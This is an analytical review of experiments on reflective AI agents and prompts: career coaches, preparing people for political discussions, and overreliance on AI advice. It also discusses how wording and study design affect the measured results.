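The paper's title names accountability as the mechanism, but the evidence for this is weak. The total difference in progress between the coach and the questionnaire was only 0.11 points and could be due to chance, so the trial didn't detect an advantage for accountability to explain. The trial also randomized who had the coach but not who felt accountable, so people who were already keen to get on with their goals may have reported both more accountability and more progress.

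The coach also helped people write more specific goals. A Claude Sonnet model, from the same family as the coach, scored each goal from 0 to 4 on how clear its deadline and measure of success were, without knowing which group it came from. Goals averaged 2.04 with the coach, 0.85 with the questionnaire and 0.75 with no support. The gap is probably real, given its size. But a form with boxes for the deadline and target might close much of it, and nobody has tested one.

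Leon also let people set goals outside their careers. About 40% of the goals set with the coach had nothing to do with work, compared with 11% of those set with the questionnaire. The progress ratings therefore compare different kinds of goals, and progress on a goal doesn't show that it was worth choosing.

Nepal et al. and Schimpf et al. draw on the same research, which finds that people respond socially to machines that use language, even when they deny doing so. Feeling answerable to someone probably helps people act on a goal they have already chosen, but may unsettle people who are still choosing. That would explain why the two career trials had different results, but neither trial tested it.

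### Preparing for an argument

The best result for agents comes from Li and colleagues, whose participants didn't have to choose anything. They read about one of three US policies: work requirements for Medicaid, live facial recognition by the police, or an end to federal funding for public broadcasters. They then chatted with the agent, wrote, or watched the unrelated video, and afterwards discussed the policy for ten minutes in a text chat with two other people from the same arm.

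Both reflecting groups got the same three questions, which asked for their current view and the main reason for it, what they knew and what they were only assuming, and how someone who disagreed might argue. Discussions after writing answers to these questions were about as good as after the video (d = 0.05). Discussions after a chat with the agent were better than after the video (d = 0.31) or after writing (d = 0.27).

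The agent's advantage over writing came mostly from groups whose members disagreed at the start. It was 0.30 in those 303 groups. In the 88 groups where nobody held an opposing view, it was 0.07, which could easily be due to chance. The agent seems to have helped people deal with those who disagreed with them.

Two participants who both strongly opposed facial recognition illustrate the difference. The one who reflected in writing worried about privacy and being unable to opt out, noted that the technology probably helps to solve crimes, and then told the group mainly about police officers who had abused cameras. The other, who talked with the agent, began with the same worries. The agent argued that identifying suspects quickly might be worth the loss of privacy, and asked how a supporter would answer those worries. This participant told the group that the technology could help to catch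 criminals and find missing people, but that an agency that had it could use it for anything. Both remained as strongly opposed as before. Li and colleagues chose these two to illustrate the result, so they aren't evidence for it.

The written questions had an effect, but not a helpful one. People who answered them rated their understanding of the policy lower than people who watched the video (d = −0.20), mainly because the form asked what they didn't know and 42% admitted to a gap, compared with 22% of those who talked with the agent. Admitting a gap may be good for a person's humility, but it wasn't associated with better discussion. One person asked on the form how the Medicaid rule differed from the previous policy and was still asking when the group met. People who answered the written questions also held slightly more extreme views than people who watched the video (d = 0.14).

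These results concern the quality of a discussion, not of a decision, since the groups didn't have to agree on anything. More people revised their rating of the policy straight after talking to the agent (30%) than after writing (23%) or watching the video (17%). But between the start of the study and the end of the discussion, ratings moved by about three-quarters of a point in every condition. People who had talked to the agent did more of their rethinking before the discussion than the others did.

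### Who scored the discussions

The scoring needs a closer look because Li and colleagues used the same language model, Google's Gemma 4, to run the reflection and to judge the discussions. On justification, one of the seven dimensions, a bare opinion scored 0 and a message with two fully explained reasons scored 3. A group's score was the average over its relevant messages.

A model might favour the kind of argument that it encourages, so Li and colleagues checked the scores in three ways. The judge, Gemma, rated every message three times and was highly consistent. A second Google model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, then rated all 10,486 messages, and its scores for the groups correlated at .88 with Gemma's. Three people also rated each of 108 messages. They agreed with Gemma on whether a message was relevant 93.5% of the time, and on the 89 messages that both they and Gemma counted as relevant, the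 total scores correlated at .70.

Human raters and Gemma agreed less on the details. Their total scores for a message were within one point of each other only 48% of the time. Their ratings of respect for the groups a policy affects were almost uncorrelated (.05), probably because nearly every message got a similar score.

The checks make it unlikely that the scores are noise. They are weaker evidence against the two models sharing a taste, since both come from Google and 108 messages are too few to compare the arms on human ratings alone. Some of the agent's effect may also come from encouraging people to consider the other side, since the scoring rewards acknowledging counterarguments. But the written questions asked people to do this too, and didn't raise their scores.

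The agent's advantage over writing also depends a little on the method of averaging. The main analysis averages over messages, so a member who writes twenty messages counts four times as much as one who writes five. When Li and colleagues weighted members equally, the agent's advantage over writing fell to d = 0.23 and just missed statistical significance. Its advantage over the video was more robust (d = 0.29). The evidence that an agent prepares people better than nothing is therefore stronger than the evidence that it prepares them better than a form.

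### Moderating political views

Enríquez's agent did even less than Li's. *AI Should Facilitate Democratic Deliberation at Scale* (2026) describes it as asking people for arguments in support of their position without adding any outside information. In the first of the two experiments, on gun regulation based on mental health, people with extreme positions moderated them more after talking to this agent than after reflective writing. The agent also did better than a chatbot that helped people manage their emotions and one that corrected their grammar. The grammar chatbot is a useful comparison because it gave people an AI to interact with but did not prompt them to reflect.

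The second experiment, on abortion, handguns and voter identification, compared the agent only with the grammar chatbot, so it doesn't help settle whether an agent works better than a written list of questions. People with extreme views again became more moderate, gave more money across party lines and endorsed fewer extreme comments. The donations and endorsements are actions, which makes them better evidence than ratings on a scale. Only some of the effects remained a month later.

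Surprisingly, asking people to defend their own view can soften it. Many psychologists would expect the opposite, and the writers in Li's study did become slightly more extreme. Enríquez's analysis of the conversations suggests that people considered other perspectives more but didn't argue any better. Explaining a position to something that replies may make people imagine how it sounds to others, but the experiments don't test this separately.

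Moderation is also a poor measure of good judgement. Many Americans held a moderate view of slavery in the 1850s, and they were wrong. An agent that moves everyone towards the middle will improve extreme views that are wrong but worsen those that are right.

### Why the results differ

One explanation is that an agent helps more than a form when it supplies something people lack. People in a political argument often don't know their opponents' reasons, and Li's agent could offer them one opposing consideration. Someone planning a career already knows more about their own interests than a chatbot does. The career agent might have helped by raising doubts, but it rarely did.

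*Dialogue Design Shapes the Intergroup Attitudinal Effects of AI-Assisted Political Argumentation* (Zhu, Naqvi and colleagues, 2026) provides some evidence that a conversation with an AI can do more than writing alone. In the study, 527 Americans argued about political issues, either with a chatbot or in an essay. The chatbots took the opposite side, so they weren't reflective agents. Among people who argued for their own view, those who used a chatbot shifted their opinions further towards the other side than the essay writers did (d = 0.43). They also reported understanding the other side better at the time (d = 0.74).

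When people had to argue against their own view, the chatbot had no advantage in changing opinions, and those who used it reported understanding the other side less well than essay writers did (d = −0.53). Writing an essay against one's own position already requires working out the opposing case, and a chatbot that argues for the person's original view may interfere with that. Across all arms, Zhu and colleagues found no general advantage for AI. Only 58 people wrote essays, so these effect sizes are very uncertain.

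This explanation doesn't account for Enríquez's first experiment, where the agent added no information and still did better than writing. A second possibility is that agents have an immediate effect that fades. Li and colleagues measured their main outcome within the hour, while the career trials waited days or weeks. Most of the differences in Li's surveys had also disappeared by the end of the group discussion. But Zhu and colleagues found signs of the opposite pattern. People who had argued against their own view with a chatbot scored higher on a general measure of empathy two weeks later, though the analysis was exploratory and the rise was small.

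The agents also differed. Li and colleagues instructed theirs to avoid praise and persuasion, to ask a question only if the answer would deepen the person's thinking, and to go through a list of checks before every reply. Most users rated the agent as neutral, which suggests that the instructions worked. But Li and colleagues don't report coding the transcripts as Nepal and colleagues did, and the career agent's users may well have found it pleasant and neutral too. A newer model with better instructions might have matched or beaten the form in the career trial.

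Chance may also explain some of the split. These differences are all small, and a few more talkative groups in one arm could have kept Li's comparison with writing from reaching statistical significance.

### The comparisons that are missing

The proposed trial with job offers could separate most of these explanations if researchers varied the format and the opposing argument independently. Half of the people answering written questions and half of those talking with an agent would also get one argument against the option they were leaning towards, such as a long commute they hadn't mentioned. In both formats, a program would write the argument from the person's own description of the offer. If the argument helps as much on a form as in conversation, the agent's advantage comes from the information it gives people, which a form can also provide. If the argument helps more in conversation,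 the conversation itself accounts for part of the advantage.

In the study arms that use the agent, the researchers could test the effect of pressure directly. Whenever someone declined to choose, a random draw would decide whether the agent asked again or moved on. Hesitant people would then be equally common among those who were asked again and those who weren't, which removes the main objection to the finding by Nepal and colleagues. The researchers would also need to match the time people spend in each arm and count how many opposing arguments the agent delivered. Nepal and colleagues suggest having a separate model deliver these arguments, because their agent ignored the instruction to do so.

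If a model does any of the scoring, it should have no connection to the agent. For political views, researchers could replace moderation as the outcome measure with questions that have correct answers, such as what a policy would require of a particular person. This would test whether people understood the policy better, not just whether they agreed more.

How many people the trial needs depends on how small a difference would matter. For the usual 80% chance of detecting a difference of size d:

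people per arm ≈ 15.7 / d²

Detecting a difference of d = 0.08, the gap between the AI coach and the questionnaire, with 80% power would take about 2,450 participants per group, compared with 390 for d = 0.2. Few organisations would pay for a coach to gain 0.08 standard deviations of self-rated progress, so researchers should decide beforehand what difference would justify the cost. If the coach's advantage is smaller than that, the questionnaire is the better choice.

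## How trust in the AI distorts the results

The trials that compared agents with forms mostly scored plans, goals and discussions, which have no correct answers. Trials whose tasks have correct answers can directly measure whether people chose better, but many emphasise a fall in overreliance instead. People who follow less wrong advice are showing better judgement if they have become better at spotting it, but not if they now trust all of the AI's advice less, including the good advice.

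### When less overreliance means worse decisions

When there are only two options, anyone who rejects wrong advice gets the right answer, and anyone who rejects right advice gets the wrong one. So accuracy depends on three numbers:

accuracy = a(1 − u) + (1 − a)(1 − o)

Here a is the share of advice that is right, u is underreliance as a share of the right advice, and o is overreliance as a share of the wrong advice.

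Suppose, to use invented numbers, that a reflection prompt cuts overreliance from 50% to 35% and raises underreliance from 10% to 20%.

| Share of advice that is right | Accuracy without the prompt | Accuracy with the prompt |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 70% | 72.5% |
| 60% | 74% | 74% |
| 80% | 82% | 77% |

As with forcing in the nutrition experiment, the prompt has a break-even point, equal to the fall in overreliance divided by the sum of both changes, or 15 / (15 + 10) = 60%. A researcher who reported only overreliance would call the prompt a success in every row.

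Many researchers explicitly measure only overreliance or only underreliance. Of the 22 experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, 13 measured overreliance and only 8 measured underreliance, though some others counted how often people switched from a wrong answer to correct advice.

How often people follow an AI is also a poor measure of how well they choose. *An Empirical Evaluation of Predicted Outcomes as Explanations in Human-AI Decision-Making* (2022) gives an example in which an AI is right two-thirds of the time and people follow it two-thirds of the time. If the AI gives nine pieces of advice and six are right, someone who follows those six and overrides the other three gets all nine decisions right. Someone who overrides three of the six and follows the rest gets only three right.

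Signal detection theory, which *Quantifying Retrospective Human Responsibility in Intelligent Systems* (2023) applies to decisions made with an alerting system, separates how well people tell cases apart (sensitivity) from how readily they say yes (the response criterion). For advice, sensitivity is:

d′ = z(share of right advice followed) − z(share of wrong advice followed)

The function z turns a share into a position on the normal curve, so 50% becomes 0 and 84% becomes about 1. In the invented example, people follow 90% of right advice and 50% of wrong advice without the prompt, which gives a d′ of 1.28. With the prompt, they follow 80% and 35%, which gives a d′ of 1.23. The prompt makes people less likely to follow advice, but no better at telling good advice from bad.

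### An AI that questions people's reasons

Something similar seems to have happened in an experiment by Tian and colleagues. They analysed data from 402 people who sorted 20 houses into three price bands, using eight facts about each house, such as its living area and kitchen quality. One group worked alone. The other three judged five houses alone, ten with AI help and five alone again. One of these groups saw the AI's prediction and its main reasons, and another saw evidence for and against each band but no prediction, as Miller proposed.

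The last group used an AI that prompted them to examine their reasons. Each person chose a price band, ticked the facts behind the choice and rated their confidence. The program calculated how likely that band was from the ticked facts alone, then recalculated after adding or removing one fact at a time. Suppose someone ticked living area and fireplaces and chose the top band, but the poor kitchen made that band much less likely. The program would prompt them to say how their confidence would change if they took the kitchen into account. It would then show how much the calculated likelihood changed, along with a comparison from past sales. It could also present the best case for another band, but it never showed its own prediction.

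| | AI showed its prediction | AI questioned people's reasons |
|---|---|---|
| Overreliance | 67% | 54% |
| Underreliance | 20% | 28% |
| Mental demand (1 to 5) | 3.3 | 3.9 |

All three differences were statistically significant, but accuracy was no better. People whose reasons the AI questioned were not significantly more or less accurate than any other group, including people with no AI. The other two AI groups were both more accurate than people with no AI. When Tian and colleagues weighted the three price bands equally, no group did better than another.

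The AI was right about eight of the ten houses, so the accuracy formula gives at most 70% for people who saw its prediction and 67% for people whose reasons it questioned. Actual accuracy could be lower because there were three price bands, and someone who rejected a wrong prediction could still choose another wrong band. Calculated from the group averages, d′ was 0.39 with the prediction and 0.47 with the questions, so both groups were poor at telling right predictions from wrong ones.

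The word "overreliance" is also slightly misleading here. The questioning group never saw the AI's predictions, so Tian and colleagues counted how often people's final answers matched the hidden prediction. About 63% of the houses in the dataset were in the middle band, so a person and the AI could easily make the same mistake independently. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) notes that nobody can infer reliance when a person's first answer already agrees with the advice. Each person saw only two houses that the AI got wrong, so individual overreliance scores are very rough.

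Questioning reduced overreliance among people who knew something about real estate (d = −0.77), people with at least a bachelor's degree (d = −0.66) and people who said they were very familiar with AI (d = −1.35), but not detectably among the others. Those very familiar with AI also did better with questioning than working alone on the measure that weights the three bands equally. But only 93 people in the experiment described themselves that way, and those who worked alone did worse than others who worked alone, so the group had more room to improve. Tian and colleagues tested many subgroups, so some differences this large would turn up by chance. Among people without a degree, those who got questions trusted the AI less than those who saw predictions.

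Most people didn't enjoy the system much. Of the 102 people who gave a usable answer, 75 said they would rather have seen the AI's prediction. One said the system "made me doubt my answers more".

### Answering before asking the AI

In *Thinking Twice*, Hussein Keke, Eisenhardt and Meske (2026) report a result that looks much better for reflection. They gave 130 people in the UK two puzzles that usually draw a quick wrong answer. In one, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Most people first think the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5. The other was the Monty Hall problem, in which a game-show contestant should switch doors after the host reveals a losing one.

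Some people had no help, and some could click on prepared ChatGPT prompts straight away. The rest answered first, as in one of Buçinca and colleagues' designs, then saw the puzzle again with the prompts and gave a final answer. They could skip the first answer, but almost nobody did.

| | Correct answers | Prompts used per person |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 33% | – |
| AI available at once | 49% | 0.63 |
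| Answer first, then AI | 67% | 1.33 |

The people who answered first got only 38% right before they saw the AI, so they started out much like everyone else. Hussein Keke and colleagues think answering first helps people notice when their intuition conflicts with the AI's response, which makes them think more carefully.

The difference in prompt use could explain the whole 18-point gain in the experiment, even if reflection had no effect. The 41 people with immediate access used 26 prompts over 82 puzzles, so they had help on at most 32% of them. The 39 people who answered first used 52 prompts over 78 puzzles, so they had help on at most 67%. If everyone who used a prompt solved the puzzle, and everyone else did as well as people without AI, the two groups would score about 54% and 78%, a larger gap than the experiment found. Some people probably used several prompts on the same puzzle,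 so this calculation probably overstates the effect of the prompts.

ChatGPT's answers were always right (a = 100%), so the accuracy formula reduces to 1 − u. Overreliance therefore can't do harm, and anything that makes people consult the AI more will raise their scores. With an AI that was often wrong, the same design could have lowered scores. Hussein Keke and colleagues acknowledge that they did not study AI errors or overreliance.

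The study also removed 17 people afterwards because their reported use of ChatGPT didn't match the prompts they had clicked. The final groups had 50, 41 and 39 people, which suggests that most of the removals came from the two groups with AI. That makes the comparison with people who had no AI a little less reliable.

### A question that sounds like a hint

The people who answered first may also have wondered why the same puzzle came up again. People usually ask "are you sure?" when they think someone is wrong, as teachers often do. If an AI that seems to know the answer asks the same thing, a user may change their answer without thinking any further.

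Sometimes the AI's question is a hint. Suppose that people's first answers are right 70% of the time, and that an agent asks "are you sure?" after 80% of the wrong answers and 20% of the right ones. Someone who is asked has about a 63% chance of being wrong (0.24 / (0.24 + 0.14)), up from 30%. Switching would make sense even if they hadn't reconsidered anything. Tian and colleagues' program works partly this way, because it asks about a missing fact only when that fact would change its confidence by more than four points.

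Giving people a hint is fine, but the improvement would then come from users trusting what the AI knows, and it would disappear with an agent that didn't know the answer. If the agent asks everyone to reflect, users who take the question as a hint that they are wrong will abandon good answers.

Researchers can test for this by questioning right and wrong first answers equally often and counting the changes in both directions. Let f be the share of first answers that are right, r the share of wrong answers that people repair and s the share of right answers that they spoil. Then:

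change in accuracy = (1 − f) × r − f × s

Suppose people choosing between two options switch 20% of the time when the agent questions them, whether their first answer was right or wrong. If 70% of the first answers were right, accuracy falls by 8 points. If only 40% were right, it rises by 4 points, although nobody has used judgement. Puzzles that most people get wrong at first, such as the bat and the ball, therefore favour any prompt that makes people doubt their answers. The better sign of judgement is that people switch clearly more often when their first answer was wrong than when it was right.

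*REIN* (2026) reports this kind of count for a language model that reviews its own drafts. The model corrected 82 of 747 wrong drafts (11.0%) and made 22 of 2,454 right ones wrong (0.9%), for a net gain of 60 answers, or about 2 points of accuracy. Because most drafts were already right, making 3.3% of the right ones wrong would have cancelled out the corrections. A trial with people could report its results in the same way.

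### Challenging right and wrong answers alike

Jones, Wong and colleagues came close to running this test on people in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026). In their first experiment, 123 students answered 30 two-option questions, mostly on physics, probability and logic, and then discussed five of them with a chatbot. On the last of the five, the chatbot always argued against the student's first answer. The researchers randomized whether this was a question the student had got right or wrong, so the chatbot challenged right and wrong answers about equally often.

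The students adopted the chatbot's answer 79% of the time. They corrected 76% of their wrong answers and changed 82% of their right answers to wrong ones. The difference between these two rates is small enough to be due to chance. Accuracy was 51% before the conversation and 47% after it, but average confidence rose from 21% to 76%.

Participants had been unsure of these answers, which made them easy to persuade. In a later experiment, Jones and colleagues chose questions on which people were about 90% confident, and used either a chatbot or another participant as the adviser.

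| First answer and adviser | Wrong answers repaired | Right answers spoiled |
|---|---|---|
| Unsure, chatbot | 76% | 82% |
| Confident, chatbot | 78% | 63% |
| Confident, human | 65% | 33% |

People who were confident at the start resisted false arguments better, probably because they knew more about the question. They also judged other people's arguments better than the chatbot's, though this difference could be due to chance. With the chatbot, the gap between repairs and spoils just missed statistical significance.

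Reflective agents ask questions instead of arguing for an answer as these advisers did, so they would presumably change fewer people's minds. But some also raise an opposing consideration, and the experiments show that people can find an opposing case convincing whether or not it is right. Conversation seems to add to the effect. In another of Jones and colleagues' experiments, people gave up a confident, correct answer 42% of the time after talking with the chatbot, and 17% of the time after reading a message that only stated the wrong answer.

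### Trust in an assistant that is always wrong

Before the final question, Jones and colleagues had given the students four conversations in which the chatbot argued for the right answer every time, half the time or never. The students in the first experiment learned the correct answer after each conversation, but the 128 other students in the second did not.

| Chatbot's record in the first four conversations | Persuaded on the last question, with feedback | Persuaded on the last question, without feedback |
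|---|---|---|
| Always right | 95% | 90% |
| Right half the time | 80% | 88% |
| Always wrong | 61% | 89% |

People trusted the bad adviser less when they got feedback, although it still persuaded most of them. Without feedback, its record made no difference. An experiment that randomly assigned feedback found the same pattern on questions where people were confident and right. With feedback, the reliable chatbot persuaded 67% of people and the unreliable one 21%. Without it, the figures were 38% and 48%, a gap that could be due to chance.

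In the second experiment, all the students read an instruction to think critically because the adviser might be wrong. They said the always-wrong chatbot had made more errors than the always-right one, but they followed both equally often. A questionnaire about trust would therefore have given the wrong idea of what they did.

Other evidence suggests that such general reminders do little. According to the review *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026), a warning that ChatGPT can make mistakes did not change how people used its diagnostic advice. Other measures made people more sceptical of AI in general without reducing the influence of particular false claims. Telling people where a system tends to fail worked better. A general prompt such as "think about whether to trust this" may also lower people's trust without helping them find the error.

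People mostly use reflective agents for decisions that give no feedback, or none for years. Someone who takes a job after talking to an agent, for example, will not soon find out how the other job would have gone. Experiments that tell participants whether each answer was right may therefore make people look better at adjusting their trust than they would be in ordinary use.

### Losing the option of "I don't know"

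A two-way choice also leaves out the option of not answering, which is sometimes the best decision, for instance when a person needs to find out more before accepting an offer. Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026), in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, ran five experiments with 3,132 people to test whether AI affects people's willingness to decline to answer. They asked six questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of the turtle in the animated film *Momo*, and let people decline any of them. They picked details that a language model would probably get wrong, and the small model they used nearly always did.

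In the first experiment, people without AI declined 36% of the questions, and people who could consult the AI declined 6%. In a repeat with stored AI answers, the figures were 44% and 3%. Across the conditions without money at stake, people without AI got 27.5% of the questions right, and people with it got 9.2%. Confidence, measured in one experiment, rose from about 30 to 76 out of 100. So the AI not only filled gaps in people's knowledge but also replaced answers that some of them would have got right.

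Marcoccia and colleagues then paid people 10 cents for a right answer, took away 10 cents for a wrong one and gave nothing for declining. With a reminder before each question, people without AI declined 41% of the questions and got 27% right, while people with AI declined 8% and got 16% right. Under these payments, the average person would lose about 3 cents over the six questions without AI and about 36 cents with it. Payment did make people with AI more careful, since they consulted it less often and got more answers right than unpaid people did. When the AI's answer appeared automatically, people still almost never declined.

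The AI in these experiments was wrong by design. If it had usually been right, answering more questions would have been sensible. The experiments therefore don't show how large the effect is with current assistants, and newer models answered many of the same film questions correctly. The experiments also tested only an AI that gives answers. An agent that asks "what are you assuming?" might restore some of people's willingness to say "I don't know", or might reduce it further if explaining a guess makes people feel they know the answer. A trial could detect either effect only if it let participants decline to answer.

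### A design that separates trust from judgement

A trial could use questions with two possible answers, chosen so that people's first answers are right about half the time. Switching answers at random would then leave accuracy unchanged on average, since it would correct as many answers as it spoiled. People would first answer each question alone and rate their confidence, or say "I don't know". A right answer would earn 10 cents and a wrong one would cost 20, so answering would pay on average only for people who are more than two-thirds sure. If the amounts were equal, saying "I don't know" would never pay better than answering.

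A program that doesn't know the correct answer would decide at random whether to ask "what might make this wrong?" Only half of the participants would be told that the question appears at random. If people change their answers much more when they haven't been told, they are reading the question as a hint. To have the usual 80% chance of detecting a difference between a repair rate of 30% and a spoil rate of 20%, the researchers would need about 290 questioned answers that were initially wrong and 290 that were initially right, and more if each person contributes several.

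After the question, everyone would see the AI's advice automatically, which removes the difference in AI use that makes the answer-first experiment hard to interpret. The AI would be right 60% of the time for some people and 90% for others. Nobody would receive feedback until the end, because feedback teaches people how much to trust the AI. The researchers would record each person's answer at every stage and measure reliance only where the advice differed from the answer the person gave just before seeing it.

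Researchers could then use the method in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) to divide people's losses into two parts. The method compares people with an ideal decision-maker who follows the AI equally often but picks the best occasions to do so. The gap between them is the loss from poor judgement about when to follow the advice. Any further loss comes from following the AI too often or too seldom overall, which is the part that trust affects. A prompt that only makes people warier would probably help with the AI that is right 60% of the time and hurt with the one that is right 90% of the time. A prompt that improves judgement should reduce the first loss with both.

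## How the wording of a prompt changes its effect

"What might make this wrong?" is only one way to ask someone to think again. If someone in BIT's hotel scenario is about to keep the $300 room instead of taking the library's, a designer who wants them to reconsider could write any of these:

| Style | Wording | What it tells the person |
|---|---|---|
| Open question | What are your reasons for keeping the hotel? | Very little, except perhaps that the choice needs defending |
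| Leading question | Isn't the $300 gone whichever room you use? | The fee shouldn't count |
| Counter-argument | Some people would take the library, since the room is better and free. | The best case for the other option |
| What-if | What if you had paid nothing for the hotel? | The fee may be driving the choice |
| Step-by-step explanation | You can't get the $300 back. So you have spent it either way. That leaves only the rooms to compare, and the library's is better. | The whole argument, and in effect the answer |

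Only the open question clearly leaves the answer to the person. The leading question makes a statement in the form of a question. The what-if question contains no verdict, but it picks out the one fact that matters. If a leading question works better than an open one, the extra information may be the reason, and a plain statement of the same fact might have worked as well.

### Explanations turned into questions

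In *Don't Just Tell Me, Ask Me*, Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2023) had 204 people judge whether statements about divisive social issues were logically valid. They compared no feedback, an AI's explanation, and the explanation reworded as a question. The AI was always right. People recognised flawed statements better with the questions than with either the explanations or no feedback.

Microsoft's *AI-framed questioning*, a page of design guidance, reproduces one of the items. The statement claims that governments can't bring about equality of opportunity, because Britain's 2010 Equality Bill was repealed. The AI asks whether the failure of one British bill means that no other government action could succeed. Almost anyone would answer no. The question already points to the weak point, the jump from one case to all cases, and the reader only has to reject it. The question also assumes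 that the bill failed, although it became the Equality Act 2010, which is still in force. That didn't matter in a test of logic, but it shows how a question can draw attention to one flaw and away from another.

According to Business Digest's *Don't believe everything AI tells you*, half the participants accepted the claim that video games cause aggression because one player stabbed another, while 70% spotted the fallacy when the idea was phrased as a question. The magazine chose this single example, so it is a poor guide to the average effect.

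The improvement is on flawed statements, and a question beginning "does it follow" makes people suspicious whether or not anything is wrong. This improvement shows better judgement only if the questions don't also make people more likely to reject sound statements. Since the AI never made a mistake, the experiment also can't show what happens when a question points to a flaw that isn't there.

Later work has been more cautious. Microsoft recommends the technique but warns that measures against overreliance can backfire. *Engaging with AI* (Chen, Luo and Sra, 2025) tested AI-generated questions as one of several ways to present AI support. After using the questions, people trusted the AI less and found the system simpler, but didn't rate it as significantly less accurate.

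A statement may also have the effect that Danry and colleagues wanted from a question. *Contrastive Explanations That Anticipate Human Misconceptions Can Improve Human Decision-Making Skills* (2024) tested, with 628 people, explanations that contrast the AI's reasoning with the answer a person would probably give. These improved people's own skill at the task more than ordinary explanations did, without making their decisions less accurate. Both these explanations and Danry's questions address the mistake a person is likely to make, and that may matter more than whether the prompt is worded as a question.

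### Eight styles of advice

Sabouri, Saghi and colleagues (2026), in *It Matters How You Say It*, compared many more wordings, eight in all. In their study, 98 people judged whether 40 claims were true or false and said how sure they were. They could then ask for advice, which they did 77% of the time, and revise their response before learning the right answer. Everyone saw all eight styles of advice, which the researchers wrote by hand from Wikipedia evidence.

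| Style | What the advice contained | Change in accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Direct answer | The key fact | Improved (p < 0.001) |
| Step-by-step explanation | A chain of reasoning to the answer | +21.6 points (p < 0.001) |
| Absurd advice | Relevant facts mixed with obvious nonsense | +17.7 points (p < 0.001) |
| Incomplete advice | Evidence with the key detail removed or altered | +13.2 points (p < 0.01) |
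| Misleading advice | A plausible case for the wrong answer | Improved (p < 0.05) |
| Extra context | Facts surrounded by side details | +10.3 points (p = 0.088) |
| Competing interpretations | Questions suggesting other ways to read the facts | No significant change (p = 0.064) |
| Socratic question | A question about missing information | No improvement (p = 0.57) |

Average accuracy rose from 56% before advice to 72% after it. Gains were largest with direct answers and step-by-step explanations. The paper names each as the best in different passages, and its text gives no figure for direct answers.

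Socratic questions did worst. People took 18 seconds longer over each claim than with direct answers and revised their responses least often, 63% of the time compared with 80% for direct answers. Revisions towards the truth outnumbered revisions away from it by 6.7% of all revisions with Socratic questions and 55.8% with direct answers. If every revision went one way or the other, about 53 in 100 moved towards the truth with Socratic questions and 78 in 100 with direct answers. People nevertheless became more confident after every style of advice.

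They ranked extra context above all the other styles, although its gain in accuracy could be due to chance. Direct answers ranked in the middle. A company that chose its assistant's style by asking users which they liked would probably not end up with the most accurate one.

One of the Socratic questions suggests why they failed. For the claim that Phil Knight created the company ASICS, the question was "How are Nike and ASICS connected?" This doesn't help someone who doesn't know that Knight co-founded Nike. Someone who knows more may do worse, because the companies are connected. Nike began by selling shoes made by the Japanese firm that later became ASICS. Danry's readers, by contrast, were given all the information they needed.

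### An easy set of claims looks like a good style

Sabouri's comparison has a serious flaw because it tested each style on a different set of five claims. Nobody saw the ASICS claim with a direct answer, for example. A style could therefore look effective only because any advice would have settled its five claims.

More participants would not solve this. Let C be how much the gain from advice varies from claim to claim, and P how much it varies from person to person. Then, roughly:

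(uncertainty in a style's average gain)² = C² / number of claims + P² / number of people

With 98 people the second term is small, but with five claims the first can be large. Suppose C is 15 points (an invented figure) and all eight styles are equally good. Each style's average would typically be off by 15 / √5, or about 7 points, and the best and worst styles would usually be about 19 points apart. That gap is almost as large as the gain from step-by-step explanation. The paper's significance tests allow for differences between people but not between claims, so they can't rule out that the gain arose this way.

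Sabouri and colleagues chose claims that people had got right about equally often. But a sentence of advice can still help more with one claim than with another that is equally difficult.

Another problem is that 26 of the 40 claims were false, so someone who answered "false" every time would have scored 65%, more than people scored before they got advice. Any style that made people suspicious could therefore raise accuracy, which may be why nonsense worked so well. Sabouri and colleagues raise this possibility and describe the study as exploratory.

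The remedy is to rotate the styles over the claims. With three styles and three sets of claims, it looks like this:

| | Claims 1–5 | Claims 6–10 | Claims 11–15 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First group of people | Direct answer | Step-by-step | Question |
| Second group | Question | Direct answer | Step-by-step |
| Third group | Step-by-step | Question | Direct answer |

Each claim now appears in every style, so an easy set of claims helps all styles equally. With eight styles, the same 98 people would form eight groups of about 12. This design requires more writing, since 40 claims in eight styles need 320 pieces of advice instead of 40.

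Each style also needs several wordings, because with only one wording per claim, researchers can't tell a bad style from a badly written question. "Which company is Phil Knight best known for founding?" is as Socratic as the question about Nike and ASICS, and would probably have helped more people. Three wordings of each piece of advice would make 960 in total. That is a lot to write by hand, but a language model could draft them for people to check.

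### Asking about assumptions or asking "what if"

Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) gave all 214 participants the same five writing tasks and changed only the prompt. In each task, such as reorganising the minutes of a council meeting, participants received an AI's plan and a draft based on it. Three of the plans contained a deliberate error, such as a missing step. Participants rated how ready the work was to use, responded to a prompt, rated the work again and wrote feedback.

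One group had to pick a step in the plan and identify what the AI had assumed in choosing it. Another had to pick the most critical step and consider what would happen if it failed or changed. A third group did both, and a fourth just clicked "Proceed".

People missed the errors least often after the assumptions prompt and most often after the what-if prompt, a statistically significant difference. But neither group differed significantly from the people who clicked "Proceed". The experiment therefore supports asking about assumptions rather than asking "what if", but it is much weaker evidence that asking about assumptions is better than asking nothing. The groups did not differ significantly in underreliance.

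A second analysis, which adjusts for people's thinking styles and experience with AI, seems to point the other way. In it, accuracy is 33% with the assumptions prompt, 42% with both prompts, 52% with no prompt and 58% with the what-if prompt. The researchers probably coded right and wrong answers the wrong way round, because the same analysis makes the tasks with errors look easier than the others, although the unadjusted results show that they were harder. Reversing the coding gives 67%, 58%, 48% and 42% respectively, which matches the unadjusted ranking. If the coding was wrong, the assumptions prompt may well have worked better than no prompt, but the paper would need a correction before anyone could rely on it.

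Overall workload was similar in all four groups. The assumptions prompt took less mental effort than the two prompts together, but not significantly less than what-if alone. To see whether the prompts changed people's trust in the work, Ghosh and colleagues counted how many revised their rating of its readiness. More people did so after the assumptions prompt than after what-if or no prompt, but these differences were no longer significant after the adjustment. The count also includes people who became more confident in a faulty plan. Participants found the two prompts together most helpful, but the group that received both was not significantly more accurate than the others.

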